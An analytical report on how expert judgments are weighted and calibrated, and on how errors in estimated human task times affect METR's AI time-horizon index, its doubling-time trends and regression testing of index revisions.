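An expert who answers 2, 4 and 8 hours has r = (0.29, 0.21, 0.21, 0.29) and scores 0.52. A colleague who answers 1, 4 and 16 hours scores 0.02, because those ranges say hardly more than the background does. The analyst averages the scores over all items. An expert's weight is then

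w = calibration × information, if calibration is at least α, and otherwise 0

In practice, the weights depend mostly on calibration. Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.008 has an average information score of 1.5, and the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 has an average information score of only 0.5. Their products are 0.012 and 0.415, so the second expert gets 97% of the weight despite being far less precise. If α is 0.05, the first expert gets no weight. The analyst chooses the α that gives the combined panel the highest product of calibration and information on the anchors.

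In theory, the cut-off also ensures that experts maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they really believe.

Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. Averaging their quantiles is easier and more common, but it can produce a narrow range in which neither expert expects to find the answer. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points with equal weights gives 5 to 6. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps probability on both of the original ranges.

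### Does weighting help on new questions?

Analysts have good reason to test experts before trusting their ranges. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. The case for weighting experts by their scores is less clear. In all but one of those studies, the weighted combination beat equal weights on the anchors (questions with known answers), but the analysts had used the same anchors to set the weights. A fair test needs different questions, and the answers to the questions of real interest usually remain unknown, so researchers set the weights on some of the anchors and test them on the rest.

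Clemen (2008, *Comment on Cooke's classical method*) raised this problem and also asked whether the method encourages honest answers to each question. He removed one anchor at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing anchor. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would occur 21% of the time.

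In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but argued that removing anchors one at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Removing an anchor always shifts weight towards the experts who judged it badly, which he later illustrated with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed on each side equally often. The two experts have predicted equally well, so they get equal weights and together give tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as good as the second, and the combination gives only a 32% chance to tails, the result it now has to predict.

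This objection seems sound. For his own test, Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 anchors each, set the weights on one half of the anchors and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 800 times if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because each study supplies two comparisons with the same experts. Performance weighting won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split them in two. The probability of winning at least nine of the eleven unsplit studies by chance is about 3%, so the evidence still favours weighting but is much weaker.

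Later tests used many more splits. Colson and Cooke report that Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division of the anchors in 62 studies and found performance weighting ahead in 45. Colson and Cooke removed studies that overlapped with their own and those that were parts of a single large study with the same experts. Performance weighting was ahead in 31 of the remaining 40. In their own 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the anchors, and performance weighting was ahead in 26. Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies and found performance weighting ahead in 42.

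The number of wins depends on the score used. The researchers multiply calibration by information, and the two components favour different methods. In the 49 studies, equal weighting had an average calibration score of 0.54 on the held-out anchors, compared with 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting won overall because its ranges were much narrower. The researchers consider the loss of calibration modest, since scores commonly differ between experts by several orders of magnitude, and doubling the information corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. The trade is reasonable for someone who needs a range narrow enough to use, but someone mainly worried that the range will miss the truth has less reason to switch from equal weighting.

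Clemen's question about honesty involves a similar choice. He and others prefer to score each answer separately. Cooke objects with an example of two weather forecasters who give the same mix of probabilities, from 5% to 95%, over 1,000 days. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days rated 5%, on 15% of those rated 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days rated below 50% and always rains on the others. The second forecaster does better on a standard score for individual forecasts, by 0.835 to 0.665, although those percentages are badly wrong. Cooke takes this as a reason to score sets of answers instead. Yet anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do better with the second forecaster. An index builder who mainly wants to sort tasks from short to long might make the same choice, while one who publishes error bars needs accurate percentages.

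The ranges may also improve single-number estimates. The simplest method is to average the experts' best guesses. When Cooke and colleagues compared methods on 570 anchors, the errors of this simple average were typically 1.46 times as large as those from pooling the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting. (They call the latter a 65% reduction in error, but a fall from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction.) In the beef example, the average guess was 533, while both pooled medians were close to the true 200. Some of this improvement may come from avoiding the arithmetic mean. Cooke and colleagues don't compare the pooled medians with a geometric mean, so someone who already uses a geometric mean for task times would probably gain less.

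Performance weights can also depend heavily on a few anchors. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the weighting scored the same as the best expert alone, so in effect one person supplied the panel's answer. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 anchors. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 anchors, only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the set. A capability index with five experts and ten anchors could easily have the same problem. Its builder would do better to use the anchors to measure the shared bias first, keep equal weights, and switch to performance weights only if they also score better on anchors held back for testing.

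### How experts have done on AI

In 2022, OECD expert panels rated AI on science questions from the PISA school tests, and the following year researchers gave the same questions to GPT-3.5. Sixteen questions have both a rating and a result, and GPT-3.5 solved 12 of them. The experts' average confidence was above 50% for 13 questions, 11 of which the model solved. They were too optimistic about the other two, at 55% and 62%, and too pessimistic about one that it solved, at 47%.

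The experts were right on 13 of the 16 questions, but answering "yes" to every question would have scored 12, so the OECD was too generous in concluding that experts can correctly assess the state of the art. The ratings do contain some information, since those on the three questions the experts got wrong were all close to 50%. The experts may also have been too cautious on the easy questions, since GPT-3.5 solved all of them while neither panel's average confidence reached 80%.

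The experts rated what a development team could achieve by adapting current techniques, but the researchers tested one existing model, so the two apparent cases of optimism may have been correct. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 solved 66% of a wider set of PISA science questions and GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 84%. Science was also easier for the experts to rate, since most of the questions were text. In mathematics, where earlier panels had disagreed most, the OECD reports that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA tasks and GPT-4 solved 40%, compared with 51% for students. No panel had rated those tasks, so the results can't be used to check expert judgment in the subject where a check would have been most useful.

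In 2025, METR published a trial of whether AI tools speed up programming. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, as economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

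The developers' second figure is more worrying than their first for anyone who collects expert judgments. A wrong forecast is understandable with a new tool, but the developers had just done the work and still got the direction wrong. Reflecting on the experience moved their answer only four points towards the truth. Every group erred on the same side, so a larger survey would not have helped.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that the actual time saving has since moved closer to the forecast. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to do with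 AI, so the true saving is probably larger. The developers' original forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it might be about right a year later. Known answers in this field therefore need a date, and an expert's score from one generation of models may not apply to the next.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In late 2025, it asked for the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The final value for 2026 can't be lower than that, so the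 median forecast for that year was at least 19 percentage points too low.

These percentages come from very few problems. A reader commenting on the post points out that the hard set contained 15, and that the best models had each solved one at the time of the survey. The experts in effect predicted that two would be solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute also found in earlier work that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

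Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents predicted METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. That exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' forecast will probably prove too low, but this won't be confirmed until a model passes 3.4 hours. The horizon is also a less reliable check on forecasts than measured times would be, because some of the task lengths used to calculate it are themselves expert estimates.

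| What people judged | Judgment | Outcome | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA science questions AI could solve | 13 of 16 | 12 of 16 | No clear direction |
| Effect of AI on developers' working time | 24% less | 19% more | AI overestimated |
| The same, judged afterwards | 20% less | 19% more | AI overestimated |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | AI underestimated |
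| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Various | Higher than forecast | AI underestimated |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open, probably underestimated |

Forecasters underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise, while developers overestimated how much AI was helping with real work. Both errors are possible because a model may do very well on self-contained problems while saving little time for someone who already knows a large codebase thoroughly. Experts therefore have no general bias about AI that an index builder could look up and subtract. Adjusting experts' answers upwards, based on the benchmark forecasts, would have made the developers' estimates worse.

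The evidence for underestimation is also weaker than it looks from the number of rows, because the four misses are far from independent. If AI progresses faster than people expect in a given year, forecasts for most benchmarks will be too low together. Even good median forecasts should be too low half the time.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The main objection to calibration is that experts may do well on questions with known answers and still be wrong on the questions that matter. An expert who accurately estimates four-hour tasks may be unable to estimate forty-hour ones. Critics of the classical model have also suggested that differences in scores reflect tiredness, distraction or the choice of anchors more than lasting skill. If so, the scores would be a poor guide to accuracy even on similar questions.

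Cooke and colleagues tested the second concern by scrambling panels. For each anchor, they shuffled the answers at random among the members, so that each artificial "expert" had a mixture of several people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of its scrambled versions in two or three studies, but it was in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, although they estimate that noise alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

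The shuffling test is good evidence against the claim that scores are random, but it only partly answers the main objection. Every question in the test was an anchor, meaning its answer was known, so the test can't show that skill carries over to a different kind of question. It also can't reveal a shared bias, because shuffling the answers to a question doesn't change their average.

The record on AI supports the objection when the two kinds of question are very different. Success at rating science questions would be a poor reason to trust somebody's estimate of time saved. The record gives less reason to doubt anchors that closely resemble the real questions, and an index builder can test how far a correction carries over by holding back the hardest anchors. In the example at the start of this section, the ratio of estimated to actual time averages 1.92 for the four tasks of up to five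 hours. Dividing the panel's 24-hour estimate for the longest task by 1.92 gives 12.5 hours, but people took 8. The correction reduced the error but still left it above 50%, even though the task was only three hours longer than the longest of the other four. This result doesn't justify applying the correction to a 40-hour task. If the corrected estimate had been close to 8 hours, and corrected estimates for several other long tasks had been similarly accurate, applying the correction to tasks of 12 or 16 hours would be easier to defend.

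Many questions that seem unanswerable can be answered by paying for the measurement. An index builder could pick a few untimed tasks at random and pay people to complete them. Random selection makes these anchors representative of the untimed tasks, unlike the tasks that were convenient to finish. Nobody will finish some of the selected tasks, and for those the builder learns only that they take longer than the time allowed. But that is enough to refute an estimate of 8 hours if capable people are still working after 20.

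Other questions have no measurable answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when artificial general intelligence will exist, and counts it as existing once more than half of its own panellists agree that it does. The definition is demanding and fairly precise, with thresholds for performance and cost, but the forecast will still be scored against another expert judgment. If the panel shares a mistaken idea of what AI can do, its forecast and its later verdict could agree and both be wrong.

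## How errors in estimated task times change the index

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, compared estimated task lengths with measured ones. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the measured length. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, he puts the standard deviation of the errors at 1.05 in natural logarithms.

Single timed attempts also vary, but less. About 80% fall within a factor of 3 of the task's length, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.78. Averaging three attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√3 = 0.45, so 80% of such averages fall within a factor of 1.8.

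In an earlier comment under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Barry said he believed somebody had told him that only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, that implies a standard deviation of 1.3, while his later figure of 1.05 would put 70% of the estimates within a factor of 3. The later figure deserves more weight because it was calculated, while the earlier one was half-remembered.

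Even the calculated value is hard to interpret, because it may combine noise with a shared bias. Estimates that are right on average and have a standard deviation of 1.05 would fall within a factor of 4 of the truth 81% of the time. Estimates that are twice the true length on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79, would do so equally often. The average ratio of estimated to measured time would distinguish the two cases, but METR's note gives only the spread. The measured times are also noisy, so 1.05 probably slightly overstates the noise in the estimates.

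### Finished and unfinished tasks

The comparison covers only tasks that somebody finished, and these may not represent the rest. Suppose a researcher estimates ten tasks at 8 hours each. Five take 4 hours and five take 16, so the estimates are right on average (the geometric mean of 4 and 16 is 8). METR pays people for up to eight hours, and they finish only the 4-hour tasks. In the comparison, the estimates are therefore double the actual times. If METR then halved all ten estimates, the 16-hour tasks would be listed at 4 hours, a quarter of their actual length instead of half.

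The eight-hour time limit also affects the measured times. abstractapplic imagines one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes them 1 to 100, with every duration equally likely. Among people who finish within the limit, both tasks have a geometric mean of about 4 hours. Without the limit, the means would be just under 5 hours and about 39 hours. The second task would probably have no measured time, since only 7% of people would finish it within eight hours. If someone did, the task would appear to take about half a day.

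abstractapplic suspects that the measured times are slightly too short and the estimates too long, possibly by a lot. Most of the easier tasks have measured times and most of the hardest have estimates, so the two errors together would make AI progress look too fast. The example of the ten tasks shows how the error could also run the other way, with the unfinished tasks longer than anyone guessed. abstractapplic's worry about incentives is reasonable, but nobody has measured the direction of the error on unfinished tasks.

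METR could get some information from the failed attempts. In the invented example of the 4-hour task, one programmer gave up after seven hours. Counting that programmer as needing at least seven hours would raise the geometric mean to at least 4.6 hours. In METR's January 2026 post on the limits of its method, Thomas Kwa agrees that counting failures this way would lengthen the recorded times, but says METR leaves them out because people often fail for irrelevant reasons.

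When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' time horizons rose by 28–47%. METR's usual method may therefore give horizons that are too short, even if some of its estimates are too long.

### How noise alone changes the horizon

Random errors in task length cancel out in an average over the 228 tasks, but not in METR's curve, which relates each model's success to task length.

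Noise in the estimated times misplaces some tasks along the curve. A few long tasks are listed as short, and even strong models fail them, while a few short tasks are listed as long, and models pass them easily. The success rate therefore falls more gradually as listed length increases, so the fitted curve is flatter than the true one.

Errors are also concentrated at the ends of the range. A task with one of the longest listed times in the suite may really be that long, or it may be a shorter task that someone overestimated. There are usually more shorter tasks than longer ones, so the longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. METR concludes in its note that the times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates.

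A simplified suite shows how large the effect can be. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of a task's true length, so that an increase of 1 means a doubling. Suppose the true lengths follow a bell curve on this scale with mean μ and variance V, and every listed length y includes independent noise with variance N. The average true value for tasks listed at y is then

μ + r(y − μ), where r = V / (V + N)

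Since r is less than 1, tasks listed far above the middle are really closer to it. A model with a true horizon h passes half of the tasks whose average true value is log h. The fit assigns it the listed length of those tasks:

log(fitted horizon) = μ + (log h − μ) / r

Suppose the middle task length in the suite is 30 minutes and the true lengths have a standard deviation of 3 doublings. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings (METR's 1.05 converted to base 2) gives r = 9/(9 + 2.25) = 0.8.

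| True horizon | Distance from 30 minutes | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 2 doublings below | 5.3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | None | 30 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2 doublings above | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 doublings above | 16 hours |

Noise in the estimated task times doubles the best model's calculated horizon, even though the estimates have no overall bias. It also makes the weakest model's horizon too low, which exaggerates the growth from the weakest model to the best. METR's real suite should be affected less, because most of its tasks have measured times.

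The flatter curve also lowers the 80% horizon of a model in the middle of the range. If the true slope is 0.6, noise reduces the fitted slope to about 0.43, and the 80% horizon of the 30-minute model falls from 6 minutes to about 3.

Barry's experiment shows how much a few results on short tasks can matter. He changed every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The original failures were real, but if a model failed a long task mistakenly listed as short, that would flatten the curve in the same way.

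### Adding noise in order to remove it

Barry couldn't remove the noise from METR's task lengths, because that would require knowing the true ones. He could add more noise, see what it did to the horizons, and work backwards. Statisticians call this method SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry applied it as follows:

1. He chose a noise level for each task. Estimated lengths got a standard deviation of 1.05, and lengths based on n successful attempts got 0.78/√n. He assumed no noise for SWAA, METR's set of very short software tasks, because METR had timed those differently and they barely affect the results of interest.
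2. He added random noise to the listed lengths, with a variance λ times that of the noise he believed was already there. He made 200 noisy copies of the data for each value of λ.
3. He fitted METR's curve to each copy and recorded the model's horizon.
4. He fitted the formula (noisy horizon / original horizon) = exp(βλ) to the results, where β measures how strongly the horizon responds to noise.
5. He set λ to −1, which stands for taking away one dose of noise, and got a corrected horizon of (original horizon) × exp(−β).

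In the simplified suite, the best model has a fitted horizon of 16 hours. Adding as much noise as the task-time estimates already contain raises it to 32 hours, and adding that amount again raises it to 64. Each addition doubles the horizon, so removing the original noise should halve it to 8 hours, the correct value.

The extrapolation is exact there because the true lengths follow a bell curve and every task has the same amount of noise. In METR's suite, long tasks are noisier than short ones and no task is longer than 30 hours, so the formula in step 4 is only an assumption.

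For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This means β is about 0.45, so each added dose of noise raised the horizon by an average factor of 1.57. But with one added dose, the changes in the middle 95% of individual copies ranged from zero to a 150% increase. Undoing changes of that size would give a horizon between about 4 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours, and Barry says he can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

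The correction brought the results of different curves closer together:

| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Change from uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Same slope for every model | 7 h 51 min | −6% |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | −39% |

The curve with one slope for all models already gave a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, so it hardly needed correcting. It also predicted held-out results best in Barry's comparison, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it did better than METR's usual curve on all but one of 12 measures. These results are a reason, independent of SIMEX, to take the lower horizon seriously, but good predictions on held-out tasks can't show that the listed task lengths are right.

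Barry also reduced every listed time above 8 hours to exactly 8. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10–15%. Some models stayed above 8 hours, which he takes as a sign that wildly overestimated long tasks aren't responsible for the high horizons. The test shows that the high horizons don't depend on whether a task takes 16 hours or 30. But it wouldn't correct a task listed at 6 hours that really takes 2, and a task listed at 20 hours that really takes 3 would still count as 8.

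SIMEX can't detect a shared bias either. The noise it adds is as likely to shorten a task's estimated time as to lengthen it, and the method assumes that the original errors were also equally likely to go in either direction.

All these corrections fall within the already wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the long tasks more often have "guesstimated" times. The interval covers the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but it is calculated as if the length of each task were known exactly. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens models' intervals by 14%.

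### Three kinds of bias and the doubling time

Many readers care less about one model's horizon than about how quickly horizons grow. METR's January 2026 table gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later in November. The doubling time between two models is

days elapsed / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

which here is 273 / log₂(320/60) = 273/2.415, or 113 days. (METR's later correction to its curve fitting would lengthen this somewhat.)

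The effect of an error in the task lengths depends on which tasks it affects.

**A uniform bias** multiplies every length by the same factor. If every length were double its true value, the true horizons would be 30 and 160 minutes. Their ratio would be the same, so the doubling time would still be 113 days.

**A bias that grows with length** stretches the scale. As in the earlier proof about distorted labels, multiplying the logarithm of each task length by a factor c also multiplies the logarithm of each horizon by c. The data then contain c times as many doublings as really happened. If c is 1.1 and the measured doubling time is 113 days, the true doubling time is 1.1 × 113, or 124 days. The doubling time changes by only 10%, even though over a 10,000-fold range of lengths, a c of 1.1 exaggerates the longest tasks 2.5 times as much as the shortest.

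A bias confined to long tasks can change the later horizon without changing the earlier one. If experts overestimated the long tasks and Opus 4.5's true horizon is 160 minutes, half the estimate, the doubling time is 273 / log₂(160/60), or 193 days. If they underestimated the long tasks and the true horizon is 640 minutes, the doubling time is 80 days.

The same errors change the doubling time less over longer periods. METR's long-run doubling time is 196 days, so six years contain about 11.2 doublings. If the last horizon is double its true value, one of those doublings didn't happen, and the doubling time rises to only 215 days. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and there are 6.5 doublings between it and Opus 4.5.

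| Error in the task lengths | True doubling time over six years | Since March 2023 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 days | 151 days | 113 days |
| Every length doubled | 196 days | 151 days | 113 days |
| Exaggeration grows with length (c = 1.1) | 216 days | 167 days | 124 days |
| Long tasks exaggerated, latest horizon doubled | 215 days | 179 days | 193 days |

The first three rows show a strong acceleration, with the recent doubling time for horizons little more than half the doubling time measured over six years. Most of this acceleration disappears in the last row. A bias can create a false acceleration or hide a real one only if it affects long tasks differently from other tasks.

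An error that doubles the latest horizon would be fairly extreme. When Barry capped task lengths at 8 hours, recent horizons fell by 10–15%. A drop of that size for Opus 4.5 alone would lengthen the doubling time from 113 days to between 121 and 125. The doubling time would reach 193 days only if METR were also wrong about the lengths of many tasks of a few hours, most of which people have completed under timed conditions, or if the tasks listed above 8 hours took far less than 8.

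Random noise can have a similar effect to a bias confined to long tasks. According to Barry's SIMEX results, noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but it raised the latest ones. Correcting for it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This lengthens the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out almost a year earlier, from about 97 days to about 118. Part of the recent acceleration may therefore come from noise, even if the experts have no bias.

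### Kwa's defence and Cunningham's objection

Kwa, a lead author on the original time-horizon paper, defends the long-run trend in his January post. He considers its slope, one doubling every six to seven months, more important than any single model's horizon. METR had found that adding independent noise to the human times hardly changed the results. He also relies on the suite's very wide range of task lengths to limit the effect of errors related to length.

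The table supports Kwa on this point, since neither of the length-related biases changes the six-year doubling time by more than about 10%. He applies the same reasoning to the start of the trend, saying it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That sixfold difference is 2.6 doublings, which is not negligible next to the 11 doublings in six years. If the trend depended only on its first and last points, moving the first one that far would change the doubling time by about a quarter. METR fits its line through many models, so the effect is smaller.

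Tom Cunningham's concern about the estimated lengths of long tasks corresponds to the last row of the table. Kwa reports it in the same post and doesn't dispute it. The concern applies only to the last few months of the trend Kwa is defending.

Those few months have influenced what people expect next. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* cites METR's January update as evidence that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 113 days gives growth of about 9.4 times a year, close to the post's figure, while one of 193 days gives 3.7 times, not far from the old rate.

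The same error also affects forecasts. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025 and doubling every 113 days, models would reach a one-month horizon in June 2027. If every task length were overestimated by a factor of two, models would need one more doubling and would get there around the end of September 2027. If only the long tasks were overestimated and the 193-day doubling time were correct, they would get there in January 2029. These dates come from extending a line through two points, so they are useful only for comparing the effects of the errors.

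Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration in METR's later results is real or a statistical artefact. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its limit lay.

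ErnestScribbler's reanalysis accounts for the uncertainty in human task times when estimating the trend, and doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation. AI wrote practically all of the code, so an independent check would be welcome. A systematic error in task times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. These results fit Kwa's view that the growth rate is much more reliable than any one model's horizon.

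ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might still change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those people would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then be listed as too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. Knowing who attempted each task would be enough to look for the bias in the measured times, but it wouldn't help with tasks that nobody finished.

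Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to think that the recent gains were substantial. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes people, rather than assuming that it rises steadily. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the growth after GPT-4 happened in the flat region, whereas the rise from 60 to 320 minutes lies outside it. If the listed lengths are right, the progress of 2025 was more impressive than the horizons alone suggest. But Nguyen and Fithian also take those lengths as given, so their result doesn't resolve Cunningham's objection.

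### When an analysis treats human times as known

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* analyses the same data with a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the data and gives a range of plausible values for each unknown. In the model, a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long the task takes people, plus a random part specific to that task, because two tasks of the same length may not be equally hard.

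Four possible curves for progress fit the past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. One is a steady exponential, two can accelerate and one levels off. The average forecast for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work is July 2032 with the steady exponential and December 2029 with a quadratic curve. The existing results therefore can't show whether growth is accelerating, even if every task length is exact.

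With steady growth, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The author warns that this interval is too narrow because the model treats the human times as known. Errors in the times for long tasks could matter as much as all the uncertainty the interval includes. In the table above, doubling the latest horizon lengthened the doubling time since March 2023 by 18%. An 18% increase would raise the 4.3-month estimate to 5.1, the top of the interval.

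Treating the times as known may also have distorted another result. According to the analysis, METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, because difficult tasks pull down the success rate at each length. Barry suggested in the comments that some of this apparent variation in difficulty is error in the estimated times. If a 2-hour task is listed at 8 hours, models will pass it surprisingly often, and the analysis will treat it as an unusually easy 8-hour task. Barry had built a similar statistical model that handled tasks with measured and estimated times separately, and used only the measured ones to calculate horizons. For recent leading AI models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the other analysis gave much shorter ones than METR's.

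Barry's model used older data and differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the estimates caused the disagreement. But the explanation is plausible, and anyone who reuses METR's data can test it by allowing more error in the estimated times than in the measured ones. Barry was surprised that critics of the time horizon had paid so little attention to tasks with only estimated times, because he expected those tasks to matter more as tasks got longer.

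METR has moved in that direction by adding longer tasks in its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the update and includes an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. Longer tasks should help distinguish between strong models, because fewer models will pass nearly all of them. They are also the most expensive tasks to time, so a horizon based on them can look more precise while depending more on estimates. New timings of the existing long tasks would be more useful for Cunningham's question about 2025, because Opus 4.5's horizon was calculated from those tasks.

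## Regression tests for a revised index

When METR revised its index in January 2026, models that hadn't changed got new scores. The horizon of GPT-4 1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. A shift like this may correct an old error or introduce a new one. Regression tests, fixed checks that programmers rerun after every change, can help an index builder find out which. The table lists seven in the order to run them. The first five mostly need computing time, while the last two need experts.

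| Test | Error it can reveal | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the old data and reproduce the old scores | An accidental change in data or code | A mistake already in the old version |
| 2. Change one component at a time | A component that moves the scores unexpectedly | An error in both the old and the new component |
| 3. Recover known values from simulated data | A mistake in the calculation | Wrong task lengths |
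| 4. Recompute without each expert | Heavy dependence on one person | A bias that the others share |
| 5. Recompute on measured tasks only | A bias confined to the estimates | A bias hidden by differences between the tasks |
| 6. Ask about old items again, blind | Drift in the judgments | A bias the experts had both times |
| 7. Score anchor items | Shared bias | A bias that is small, or limited to tasks unlike the anchors |

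### Keeping the old version

Before changing anything, the builder saves the task definitions, human times, code, published scores and every attempt by every model. Rerunning the old code on the old data should reproduce the old scores exactly, if the builder has also fixed the random seed. Running the new code on the same data then shows which scores the code change moved. METR has published the data for both versions of its index, so outsiders can do this too.

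The models' attempts are the hardest part to replace. METR recalculated horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Some very old ones, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

Published numbers also need a version label. In September 2026, METR's time horizon page still listed GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. That matches the original suite, but the January revision had raised the horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes. A script that compares every number in the text with the current data would catch this mismatch.

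### From Time Horizon 1 to 1.1

METR changed several things at once when it moved from Time Horizon 1 (TH1) to Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got only a new definition, 13 got only a new human time estimate and 13 got both, so 26 have new time estimates. METR also switched its evaluation software from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

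| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a 26% higher growth rate. METR didn't use exactly the same models for both trends, which could have caused part of the drop. However, fitting the seven models in the table gives 174 and 138 days, also a drop of 21%, so the choice of models probably isn't the reason.

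The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is weak evidence of stability, because METR had to reuse the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

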